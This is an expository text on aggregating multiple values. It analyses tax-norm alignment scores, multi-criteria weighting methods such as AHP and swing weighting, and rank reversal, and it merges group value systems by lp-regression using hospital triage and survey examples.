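Montes and Sierra attribute the product norms' lower score, 0.66 compared with 0.95 and 0.93, to how demanding the product is. But multiplying two scores between 0 and 1 always gives less than either of them, so 0.66 is not necessarily a poor result. Two scores of 0.9, for example, would give 0.81.

The 0.66 is also higher than 0.71 × 0.88, which is 0.62. This can happen because Montes and Sierra multiply the scores at the end of each path and then average the products, which generally gives a different result from multiplying the averages. The search may also have favoured norms that scored well by chance in their sample. For the maximin norms, Montes and Sierra average each value over all paths first and then take the lower average. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) treats combining before averaging and combining after averaging as different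 criteria. Suppose one path ends with a score of 1 on equality and 0 on fairness, and another ends with 0 and 1. Averaging first gives 0.5, while taking the lower score on each path first gives 0. Someone who wants every society to be tolerably equal and fair should take the minimum on each path before averaging.

### When more fairness lowers the score

When both scores are negative, their product would be positive, so Montes and Sierra put a minus sign in front of it. But they leave the rule unchanged when only one score is negative, and it gives wrong results in that case.

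Suppose equality is −0.2 and fairness is 0.1. The product is −0.02. If fairness rises to 0.8 and equality stays the same, the product falls to −0.16. The society has improved on one value and lost nothing on the other, yet its aggregate score is worse, which breaks the strong Pareto condition. If equality also rises slightly, to −0.19, the product is about −0.15. Both values have improved and the score is still lower than the original −0.02, so the rule breaks the weak condition too.

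A related problem occurs when one score is exactly 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the other score is. A society with extreme inequality, scored at −1, and a fairness score of 0 therefore outranks one with scores of −0.2 and 0.1, whose product is −0.02.

The fault appears in Montes and Sierra's results. The equality norms score better than no taxes on both values, with 0.95 against 0.34 on equality and −0.28 against −0.59 on fairness. But they score worse under the product rule, with −0.26 against −0.22. When fairness is negative, raising equality lowers the product.

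The fault probably did not affect which norms the product search selected, because the winning norms score well above 0 on both values, where a gain on either raises the product. But a government that started with a low score on one value could reject a reform that improved both. Rescaling both scores to between 0 and 1 before multiplying them would prevent this.

### Crediting individual norms

Montes and Sierra also calculate how much each norm contributes to alignment, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. They start from a baseline with no taxes, detection or fines, and introduce the four norms one at a time. A norm's Shapley value is the average change in alignment when it is introduced, over all 24 possible orders. The order matters because, for example, a fine has no effect until someone catches evaders.

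| | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Product norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Total gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Each column uses the score that the search optimised its norms for. The four Shapley values should add up to the total gain, but those for the product norms add up to only 0.83, so at least one figure in that column must be wrong.

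The 0.03 for redistribution measures only the effect of departing from equal shares, because Montes and Sierra's baseline already gives each segment a fifth of any fund. They misread it as showing that wealth becomes more equal as soon as the government collects the taxes, before it pays them back. But a tax at the same rate for everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged until the government pays the money out. Most of the 0.50 credited to the tax is therefore the joint effect of the tax and equal payments.

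Montes and Sierra find it surprising that the tax gets no credit under the product norms. The fault in the product rule probably explains this. The baseline has a negative fairness score, so when the tax comes early in the order and makes wealth more equal, it can lower the product. These losses may cancel what the tax contributes when it comes later.

### How far the two values conflict

Pursuing equality also raised fairness, though much less than the fairness norms did. Without taxes, fairness is −0.59, because only about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth of the population. Under the equality norms, that share is 36% and fairness is −0.28. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work, Montes and Sierra conclude from the −0.28 that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is fairly good for equality. The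 −0.28 is negative only because they set the score to zero when half of the evaders are in the poorest fifth.

Under these definitions, both values can also be almost fully satisfied at once. If 190 law-abiding agents had 50 each and the ten evaders had 49 each, equality would be 0.998. Fairness would be 1, because the evaders would all be in the poorest segment, however small the difference in wealth. The values conflict in the simulation because the government misses at least half of the evaders at each step and can't use taxes and payments to keep evaders poor without doing the same to everyone else in their segment. Better detection might do more to reconcile the two values than any choice of aggregation rule.

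The agents in the simulation have no values, so they cannot disagree about them. Montes and Sierra explain in the earlier version that they take the view of an external examiner, such as a tax authority. In the terms of the hospital example, their score profile has two columns but only one row. A law-abiding agent in the poorest segment might well object to a definition of fairness that counts only what happens to evaders, but the scores would not reflect that objection. Montes and Sierra note that one could return to the individual preferences in Sierra and colleagues' work.

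The agents don't respond to the norms either. Evaders keep evading whatever the fine, so fines take their money but deter nobody. By contrast, in the more recent *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) design environments in which an agent pursuing its own objective also learns to act in line with several moral values.

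### Giving each group its own value

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) adds different stakeholders to the same tax system. The government values equality, and the middle wealth segment values fairness. The richest segment wants the largest possible share of total wealth, the second richest wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second poorest represents citizens without particular values. Values belong to segments, so a citizen's values change when they move into a richer one.

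Instead of combining the five scores, Riad and colleagues search for the Pareto front, which consists of every set of norms that no other set dominates. The search needs no weights, and it makes clear what each group's ideal would cost the others:

| Best solution for | Equality | Wealth held by the richest segment | Tax rate of the poorest segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.9996 | 20% | 1% |
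| Richest segment | −0.60 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Poorest segment | −0.23 | 65% | 0% |

The richest segment's values directly conflict with the government's, since perfect equality leaves the richest fifth with exactly a fifth of the wealth. The poorest segment gets almost everything it is assumed to want under the norms the government prefers. The norms that best fit the poorest segment's own assumed values save it one more percentage point of tax but leave the society far less equal, which suggests that a low tax rate is a poor measure of what poor people want.

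Riad and colleagues also find that fairness hardly conflicts with equality, because the evaders are too few to affect the overall distribution much. This finding agrees with the example of 49 and 50 above, but the fairness scores they report go up to 7 on a formula that can't exceed 1, so those scores are not evidence for it.

Someone still has to choose one solution from the Pareto front. In a later version of the paper, Riad and colleagues let the citizens vote. Each citizen picks one of the norms at random and votes for the solution with the highest number for that norm. If the norm differs by segment, the citizen uses the number for their own segment. A citizen who picks the tax norm therefore votes for the highest tax on their own segment. The winning solution taxes the poorest segment at 70.5%, although that segment values only a low tax rate.

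The winning norms also break the paper's own rules. They catch 96% of evaders, though the limit is 50%, and the shares of the fund add up to 372%. When equality and fairness are the only values, the vote selects norms that score 0.86 and 0.80, and Riad and colleagues report that this improves on Montes and Sierra's results. But the selected norms catch 92% of evaders, which makes the problem much easier, and the comparison includes only the equality norms and the fairness norms, not the two compromises.

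## Weighting values with multi-criteria decision analysis

To choose between Montes and Sierra's tax norms, a government has to decide how much weight to give equality relative to fairness. Most methods of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) get such weights by asking people. *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model* (Pereira, Basilio and Santos, 2024) presents a software library with 70 MCDA methods.

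### The case for explicit weights

A hospital that chooses record triage over interview triage accepts less privacy in return for something else, even if nobody quantifies the trade-off. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British officials, notes that nearly all decisions imply weights, though people may not state them or apply them consistently. The main argument for MCDA is that people make trade-offs anyway, so they should write them down for others to check and dispute.

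Showing people a table of scores without weights does not avoid the problem. According to the manual, readers of such tables tend to add up the figures in each row, which treats all criteria as equally important, or to reject an option because of one bad figure. They also give too much weight to whatever is familiar, recent or memorable.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids separate weights by valuing every effect in money, according to what people would pay for it. But some effects, such as social cohesion, have no reliable price, and what people would pay depends partly on their income. MCDA can compare such effects with priced ones, but it can't show that an option does more good than harm, so the analyst should include doing nothing among the options.

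Explicit weights can also help settle a dispute. The manual describes a workshop at the computer company ICL, where managers wanted to cancel a project and its developers wanted to finish it. The first analysis only confirmed that the two sides were far apart. The next day the participants scored new options, each building on the last, and agreed on a joint venture with a partial sale, which cost ICL less and brought it more benefit. This success story comes from advocates of the method, but it shows how a table of scores can help people look for better options.

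### The additive model

Most MCDA methods add up weighted scores, as in the example of the four friends choosing how to travel:

Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the option's score on the first value, w₁ is the weight of that value, and the weights sum to one. Like the mean, this model is compensatory and assumes that the values share a common unit.

Suppose a hospital manager has to choose between the three triage rules, given these invented figures. The scores in brackets run from 0 for the worst of the three options to 100 for the best, with equal steps in between.

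| | Urgent cases missed per 10,000 patients | Patients whose record the software opens | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record triage | 10 (100) | 100% (0) | €8 (100) |
| Mixed triage | 12 (80) | 30% (70) | €10 (50) |
| Interview triage | 20 (0) | 0% (100) | €12 (0) |

Adding scores is valid only if the preference between two options that differ on some values doesn't depend on the level they share on the others. If two triage rules differ in safety and privacy but cost the same, for example, the manager must make the same choice whether both cost €8 or both cost €12. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, made this condition central to the field. The manual suggests a simple test of whether someone can score the options on one value without knowing their scores on the others. Diners, for example, can usually choose a main course without looking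 at the wine list, but their choice of wine may well depend on the main course.

The condition would fail if the manager minded opening a record only when it did not make the patient safer. She could then merge the two values into one, such as avoiding needless access to records. She could also reject every option below a minimum level of safety, if her concern for privacy no longer depends on safety above that level. If neither works, she needs a more complex formula, usually one that multiplies some of the scores.

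### Five ways to set the weights

Most MCDA practitioners now use **swing weighting**, according to the manual. The manager imagines a triage rule that is worst on every value, with 20 missed cases, every record opened and a cost of €12 per patient. If she could move one value from its worst level to its best, she would choose safety, so that swing gets 100 points. She then scores the other swings against it, giving, say, 60 points to going from every record opened to none and 40 to saving €4 per patient. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Mixed triage scores highest, with 71 points, against 70 for record triage and 30 for interview triage.

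The **analytic hierarchy process (AHP)**, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, asks how important each value is compared with each other value. People answer in words, which the method turns into numbers: 1 for equally important, 3 for moderately more, 5 for strongly more, 7 for very strongly more and 9 for overwhelmingly more, with even numbers in between. Suppose the manager's answers are:

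| | Safety | Privacy | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Privacy | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Low cost | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the answers were perfectly consistent, each would equal the ratio of two weights. These are not quite consistent. Safety counts three times as much as privacy, and privacy twice as much as low cost, so safety should count six times as much as low cost, not five. Saaty therefore uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, so that every weight grows by the same factor, λ.

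With three values, a shortcut gives exactly the same result. It multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root of each product, which gives 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46, then divides each root by the sum of all three. The weights are 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122, and record triage now scores higher, by 77 to 74.

The factor λ also measures consistency. It equals n, the number of values, if the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. Here it is 3.0037. The consistency index is (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1), or about 0.0018. Dividing this by the average index of randomly filled matrices, about 0.58 for three values, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. By convention, a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable.

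Even when the consistency ratio is low, the weights can reverse a preference the decision maker stated. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give an example with five items and a ratio of 0.07. The decision maker prefers the second item to the first by a factor of two, but the first gets a weight of 0.341 and the second 0.313.

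The **best-worst method**, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, needs fewer comparisons than AHP, 17 instead of 45 for ten values. The manager names the most and the least important value, then compares the most important value with all the others, and all the others with the least important. With three values, the comparisons are the same as in AHP, so she can reuse her answers of 3, 5 and 2. The method then finds the weights that minimize the largest difference between their ratios and her answers. These weights are 0.646, 0.229 and 0.125. Their ratios are 2.83, 5.17 and 1.83, each 0.17 away from her answer.

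**Rank-order centroid** weights require people only to rank the values by importance. They are the average of all sets of weights consistent with that ranking. With three values, the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.611, the second gets (1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.278, and the last gets (1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.111. The method is easy to use, but someone who finds safety slightly more important than privacy gets the same weights as someone who finds it far more important.

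**Entropy weighting** asks nobody anything. It calculates the weights from the scores, and gives more weight to values on which the options differ more. One divides each score by the total for that value, so that the scores become shares p, and computes the entropy

e = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln m

where m is the number of options. Entropy is 1 when all options have equal shares and 0 when one option has everything. Each value's weight is proportional to 1 − e. For safety the shares are 100/180, 80/180 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0.625. Privacy has 0.617 and low cost 0.579. The weights are therefore 0.318, 0.325 and 0.357, so low cost counts most, although the manager considers it the least important.

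These weights also depend on the scales used for the data. Applying the same formula to the missed cases, percentages and euros instead of the scores gives privacy a weight of 0.904, because the percentages run from 0 to 100 while the costs run only from 8 to 12. Interview triage then ranks first, although it ranked last under every other method.

| Method | Safety | Privacy | Low cost | Record | Mixed | Interview |
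|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| AHP | 0.648 | 0.230 | 0.122 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 23.0 |
| Best-worst method | 0.646 | 0.229 | 0.125 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 22.9 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 27.8 |
| Entropy, from scores | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.357 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 32.5 |
| Entropy, from raw figures | 0.074 | 0.904 | 0.022 | 9.6 | 70.3 | 90.4 |

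### Entropy weights in military simulations

Entropy weighting needs no human answers, so it appeals to people who want to automate ethical trade-offs. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes it for testing AI in military simulations, which run through too many situations for a commander to judge each one. The commander first approves the ethical measures, such as risk to the troops. The computer then sets the weights, and the commander chooses from a few remaining courses of action at the end.

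For each ethical attribute, the computer calculates the variance of the scores across situations under each course of action. It converts these variances into shares of their total and calculates the entropy, e, of those shares. In the simplest version, the attribute's weight is proportional to e, whereas the standard method makes it proportional to 1 − e.

This contradicts the aim of the method. Akay and colleagues write that an attribute should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for all courses of action, but entropy is highest when the shares are equal. With two courses of action, an attribute with variances of 0.04 and 0.04 has an entropy of 1, while one with variances of 0.07 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.54. Their weights are then 0.65 and 0.35, so the attribute that does not distinguish the two courses counts almost twice as much as the one that does.

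Akay and colleagues want casualties to count for less if they are high in every scenario, an aim that is also open to question. This does little harm when the task is only to rank the given options, since a value shared by every option can't change their order. But a commander who took the weight for a measure of importance would conclude that casualties hardly matter, when every option is terrible. The researchers accept that entropy weights differ from a person's own view of importance, but they assume that the commander has already built that view into the range of each measure.

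### What a weight refers to

A weight is meaningful only relative to the range of scores it multiplies. The manual's main example is a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but all the toasters on the shortlist are above average at it. The family therefore gives evenness only 15 points out of 100 and gives 30 to price, which varies by £12.

The same thing happens at the hospital if interview triage is no longer an option. The remaining options differ by only 2 missed cases instead of 10, by 70 percentage points of opened records instead of 100, and by €2 instead of €4. The manager's 100 points for safety, 60 for privacy and 40 for low cost should therefore shrink to 20, 42 and 20. Privacy now has the highest weight, 0.51, although her values have not changed. On the new scales, record triage scores 100 on safety and low cost and 0 on privacy, while mixed triage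 scores 0 on safety and low cost and 100 on privacy. Mixed triage still wins, by 51 to 49. If she kept her old weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, record triage would win by 70 to 30.

Experiments since the late 1970s have found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes, a bias known as range insensitivity. Standard AHP encourages this mistake because people judge importance before anyone has fixed the scales. The same problem arises in any survey where people rate how important privacy is to them without being told how much privacy is at stake. Their answers may be sincere and stable, but multiplying them by scores can still produce a result they would reject.

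### Splitting a value, and comparing the methods

A value also tends to gain weight when someone divides it into parts. Researchers have studied this splitting effect since the 1980s, and it occurs automatically with rank-order centroid weights. Suppose the hospital divides low cost into staff costs and equipment costs, ranks them last, and gives each option the same score on both as it had on low cost. The four weights are then 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. The combined weight of costs rises from 0.111 to 0.208, and record triage overtakes mixed triage, by 72.9 to 71.0. A developer who measured privacy in one way and accuracy in five ways could likewise give accuracy extra weight without noticing.

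Different methods also produce different weights for the same person. *On the Convergence of Multiattribute Weighting Methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2001) reports an Internet experiment in which participants made up their own decision problems and weighted their values in five ways. They used a form of AHP, direct weighting, swing weighting, trade-off weighting and SMART (the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique). In trade-off weighting, people say how much of one value they would give up for another. In SMART, they rate each value's importance relative to a reference value. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen concluded that the weights differ because each method leads people to answer with a limited set of numbers. In AHP, for example, someone who thinks one value is 1.4 times as important as another has to choose between 1 and 2.

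It is harder to establish which method is right, because nobody knows a person's true weights. Researchers can instead test how well the weights predict something else. *A multi-criterion experimental comparison of three multi-attribute weight measurement methods* (1998) reports that SMART predicted better than AHP, but that equal weights predicted better than either. At the hospital, equal weights would tie record and mixed triage at 66.7 each. Wolny (2025) rated eight weighting methods on seven criteria, including ease of use, transparency and stability, and found that none was best on all of them. Those ratings are the researcher's own assessments of what the methods are good for and do not test the methods.

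### Rank reversal

In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that in AHP, adding a copy of one option can change the order of two others. Ishizaka and Siraj present a similar example with three equally weighted values:

| | First value | Second value | Third value | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Option 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
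| Option 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of option 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

In its original form, AHP divides each score by the total for that value. Without the copy, the totals are 11, 11 and 18. Option 1 scores the average of 1/11, 9/11 and 8/18, which is 0.45, and option 2 scores the average of 9/11, 1/11 and 9/18, which is 0.47. Adding the copy raises the totals to 20, 12 and 27. Option 1 then scores the average of 1/20, 9/12 and 8/27, which is 0.37, and option 2 scores the average of 9/20, 1/12 and 9/27, which is 0.29.

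Option 2's main strength is its score of 9 on the first value, which falls from 9/11 to 9/20, a loss of almost half. Option 1's score of 9 on the second value falls only from 9/11 to 9/12. Someone who dislikes option 2 could therefore defeat it by proposing a duplicate of it.

Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, trace the problem to the units. When the totals change, a weight of one third refers to a larger amount of each value than before, so the weight has to change too. In the example above, multiplying the three weights by 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18 restores the original order. Wedley and Wijnmalen also discuss a reversal that Finan and Hurley found in 2002, in which one option leads another by 0.523 to 0.477. If a sub-value on which the two options tie is removed, the first option loses by 0.49 to 0.51, because the method reassigns the removed weight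 to the other sub-values in the same group.

Critics regard such reversals as a serious fault. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls AHP's rankings arbitrary. One reply from its defenders is that real preferences sometimes reverse in the same way. For example, a woman likes two hats equally until the shop assistant finds a second copy of one, and she then buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, likewise argues that new options can affect weights when something is scarce, and that a good method should be able to reverse ranks as well as preserve them. But rarity could be one of the values the woman scores, and a second copy of a triage rule doesn't make the first less safe or less private.

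Another reply is to divide each score by the best score on that value instead of by the total. This method is called ideal mode, and Belton and Gear proposed it. Option 2 then leads option 1 by 0.70 to 0.67, with or without the copy. The order can still reverse if a new option sets a new best score. If the scale allowed a new option to score 18 on the first value, option 2's score of 9 there would count for half as much, and option 1 would lead by 0.65 to 0.54. Belton and Gear answered that the weights must then change as well, which is correct if a weight refers to a range. Ishizaka and Siraj report guidance from other researchers to use ideal mode when new options may appear and should not affect the order of the old ones. Most comparisons of norms or AI systems meet these conditions.

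Peng, Liu and Wu (2025) object that even Belton and Gear's revised method can reverse ranks. In their example, option A loses to option B by 63 to 67 if A enters the comparison first, but wins by 28 to 18 if B does. But they start with equal weights relative to A's scores in the first case and relative to B's in the second, and these are two different judgements about what matters. In both cases, adding a third option leaves the ratio between A and B unchanged, as Belton and Gear intended.

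In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) uses simulations to argue that AHP's results are only estimates, so examples of rank reversal that treat them as exact should not count. This is a good reason not to rely much on a lead of 0.47 to 0.45. But the reversal comes from the division, not from errors in people's answers, so it would occur even if every score were exact.

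### Outranking and vetoes

Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy and colleagues began to develop in France in the 1960s, limit how far a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough important values and not much worse on any single one.

Roy's first such method, ELECTRE I, measures both conditions. The concordance index is the sum of the weights of the values on which an option is at least as good as its rival. The discordance index is the option's largest deficit on any value, divided by the largest difference between any two options on that value. With the manager's swing weights, record triage is at least as good as mixed triage on safety and low cost, so its concordance is 0.7. Its deficit on privacy is 70 out of 100, so its discordance is also 0.7.

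Suppose outranking requires a concordance of at least 0.6 and a discordance below 0.5. Record triage then fails to outrank mixed triage because its discordance on privacy is too high, which acts as a veto. Mixed triage doesn't outrank record triage either, since its concordance is only 0.3. The two are therefore incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Mixed triage outranks interview triage, with a concordance of 0.7 and a discordance of 0.3, so the manager's shortlist is record triage and mixed triage.

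The result depends on the thresholds, for which there is no firm basis. If the discordance limit were 0.8, record triage would outrank mixed triage and mixed triage would still outrank interview triage, but record triage would not outrank interview triage, because its privacy deficit against interview triage is the full 100. In the manual's example with ten options and six criteria, increasingly strict thresholds reduce the list to two options but never to one. Adding up the weights also treats values like voters with different numbers of votes, so the paradoxes of voting can arise.

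PROMETHEE, another family of outranking methods, takes the size of each difference into account, but only up to a limit. If the limit is 50 points, a lead of 20 on safety counts as 0.4 of a full preference, and a lead of 50 or more counts as 1. Multiplying these values by the weights and adding them up gives record triage a preference of 0.40 over mixed triage, and mixed triage a preference of 0.30 over record triage. Record triage's average preference over the other two options is 0.55, and their average preference over it is 0.30. For mixed triage, the averages are 0.50 and 0.29.

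PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if both figures agree. Record triage wins by more but also loses by more, so the two options remain incomparable. PROMETHEE II subtracts the losses from the wins and puts record triage first, by 0.25 to 0.21. This method always produces a ranking, but it discards the information that the two options were hard to compare.

Decision makers can also set a minimum level and use the additive model only for options that meet it. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) does this for an AI system that decides on loans. The system predicts whether applicants will repay and lends to those above a cut-off, which can differ between applicants under 26 and older ones. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of cut-offs and excluded about half because one age group's approval rate was less than 80% of the other's.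 The 80% minimum is a common legal guideline in American employment. After seeing graphs of how profit and two measures of fairness vary together, a policymaker uses AHP to weight the three. The graphs make it easier to judge the weights relative to the actual ranges. No amount of profit can make up for breaking the 80% rule, but above that level the three measures can compensate for one another.

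### Which weights support the result

Different methods and different people produce different weights, so it helps to know how much the weights can change before another option wins. The simplest check is to change one weight at a time. When the family choosing a toaster doubled the weight on even toasting, the same toaster still came first. Robustness analysis goes further and describes all the sets of weights under which a result holds.

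At the hospital, mixed triage beats record triage when

80w₁ + 70w₂ + 50w₃ > 100w₁ + 100w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of safety, privacy and low cost. This simplifies to 7w₂ > 2w₁ + 5w₃. In the same way, mixed triage beats interview triage when 8w₁ + 5w₃ > 3w₂. If the weight of low cost stays at 0.2, mixed triage comes first as long as privacy's weight is between about 0.29 and 0.67. The manager's 0.3 is only just inside this interval.

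Record triage scores highest under 55% of all possible sets of weights, mixed triage under 35% and interview triage under 10%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each option is right, because nobody has reason to think that all weights are equally plausible. They become more useful once people partly agree on the weights. If everyone ranks safety first, privacy second and low cost third, mixed triage scores highest under 56% of the remaining weights, record triage under 44% and interview triage under none. The hospital can then reject interview triage without settling the exact weights.

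People can also agree on an option while disagreeing about the weights. A patient with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would rank mixed triage first, with a score of 73 to 60, and so would the manager. For this reason, the manual recommends that groups without a consensus carry several sets of weights through the analysis before trying to merge them.

Varying the weights leaves the scores untested. If mixed triage missed 13 urgent cases per 10,000 patients instead of 12, its safety score would fall from 80 to 70 and its total from 71 to 66. Record triage would then have the highest total, even with the manager's own weights.

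## Merging the value systems of many people

If a hospital asks patients, nurses and payers to score and weight the triage rules separately, it will get a different value system from each group. It has to merge these systems if it wants a single one to guide its decisions. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) proposed a general method for this in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) knew of no other general method when they wrote *Finding Our Moral Values*.

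### The consensus closest to everyone

The method looks for the value system with the smallest distance to everyone's own. Suppose that n people each give a number x, such as the weight of privacy, and that c is the consensus. The method chooses c to minimise

(w₁|x₁ − c|ᵖ + w₂|x₂ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ|xₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where w₁ is the influence of the first person, and so on. For a whole table of judgements, it adds up the distances over all cells as well. Statisticians know this type of problem as lp-regression and have fast algorithms for it. The number p, which is at least 1, determines how much large distances count compared with small ones.

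Suppose five people give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and all have the same influence:

| p | Consensus | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (the median) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 (the mean) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.45 (halfway between the extremes) | 1.45 | 0.35 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the distance of the worst-off person. These labels fit only if a person's loss depends only on their distance from the consensus, and in the same way for everyone. The fifth person may have little at stake, but still counts as the worst off because their opinion about privacy is unusual.

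A high p also rewards exaggeration. If the fifth person claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, the median stays at 0.20, but the mean rises to 0.34 and the midpoint to 0.55.

### European values and Dutch energy policy

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values: religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity is the share of its citizens who consider religion important, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Its judgements come from questions about divorce and about whether same-sex couples are as good parents as others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The religious citizens' answers determine the country's judgements under religiosity, and the other citizens' answers determine its judgements under permissiveness. These are crude substitutes for a value system, since the share of religious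 citizens doesn't measure how strongly a country prefers one value to another. The researchers present the case only as an illustration.

Lera-Leri and colleagues extended the results in their 2024 paper. The score for same-sex parents in this table is the sum of the two consensus judgements, each multiplied by the consensus weight of its value.

| p | Weight of religiosity, countries equal | Same-sex parents, countries equal | Weight of religiosity, by population | Same-sex parents, by population |
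|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 | 0.444 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | −0.13 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | −0.12 | 0.521 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.580 | −0.12 |

If countries are weighted by population, the choice of p determines which value ranks first and whether Europe comes out as approving of same-sex parents. At p = ∞, population has no effect. The result, 0.580, is the midpoint between the scores of Czechia and Georgia, so the other 32 countries' scores could move anywhere between those two without changing it.

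Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that religiosity is preferred at every p if countries count equally, though barely at p = 1. The p = 1 result, 0.504, is actually a tie, because 17 countries put religiosity first and 17 put permissiveness first. With an even number of countries, any figure between the middle two, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, minimises the total distance equally well, and the algorithm happened to return one that favours religiosity.

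The solution at p = ∞ is not unique either, because only the item with the largest disagreement has to be at its midpoint. The 2022 paper reports 0.234 for non-religious citizens' judgement of divorce and the 2024 paper reports 0.159, and both are correct. Using the method at these two settings requires a further rule for choosing among equally good solutions.

The 2024 paper adds a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, with 795 participants, six policy options and five values. A participant's judgement of an option on a value is 1 if the participant considers the value relevant to that option, and 0 otherwise. At p = 2, the consensus is the share of participants who consider the value relevant. For example, 45% connect leadership with the option in which the municipality takes charge, and 40% connect self-determination with letting residents generate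 their own energy.

At p = 1, all 30 judgements become 0, because no value is relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. At p = ∞, they all become 0.5, because at least one participant gave a 1 and at least one gave a 0 in every case. The five values also tie in importance at p = ∞. So the utilitarian consensus (p = 1) is that no value matters to any option, and the egalitarian consensus (p = ∞) is that they all matter equally. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ lowers the largest gap between a participant's judgement and the consensus from 1 to 0.5, but raises the average gap from about 0.09 to 0.5. For these data, only settings of p between these extremes are informative for the municipality.

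### Averaging the results or the parts

The four friends of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, who are choosing between a private car and car sharing, could merge their views in two ways. They could each work out their own totals first and then average them:

| | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|
| First friend | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Second friend | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Third friend | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Fourth friend | 1.0 | 7.0 |
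| Average | 3.43 | 4.43 |

Or they could average their judgements and their weights separately, and then multiply:

| | Power | Tradition | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.375 | |
| Private car | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.54 |
| Car sharing | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.28 |

Car sharing wins both times, but its lead shrinks from 1.00 to 0.74 because the second route loses the link between each person's weights and their own judgements. The average judgements on power tie at 4, but the third friend, who cares most about power, rates car sharing 6 and the car only 2. Averaging the totals takes this into account, while averaging the weights and judgements separately applies everyone's weights equally to everyone's judgements. The two routes agree whenever all the friends share the same weights or the same judgements.

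In other cases, the second route can reverse a unanimous preference, which violates the Pareto condition. Suppose one traveller gives power a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, and another does the opposite. Each rates the car 7 on the value they weight more and 1 on the other, and rates car sharing 5 on both. Both travellers prefer the car, by 6.4 to 5. But when their ratings are averaged, the car gets 4 on each value and car sharing gets 5, so car sharing wins by 5 to 4.

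Lp-regression follows the second route, merging the judgements first and then the preferences among values. One advantage is that the group gets a value system it can inspect, with weights it can apply to options nobody has scored yet. But if the group only has to choose among options everyone has already scored, averaging the totals is safer, provided the totals are comparable between people.

Merging can also produce judgements that nobody holds, like the 4s from averaging the first and fourth friends' opposite ratings. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend merging judgements only if they differ slightly. Otherwise, people should first agree on what the value means or divide it into separate values, such as personal security and public security.

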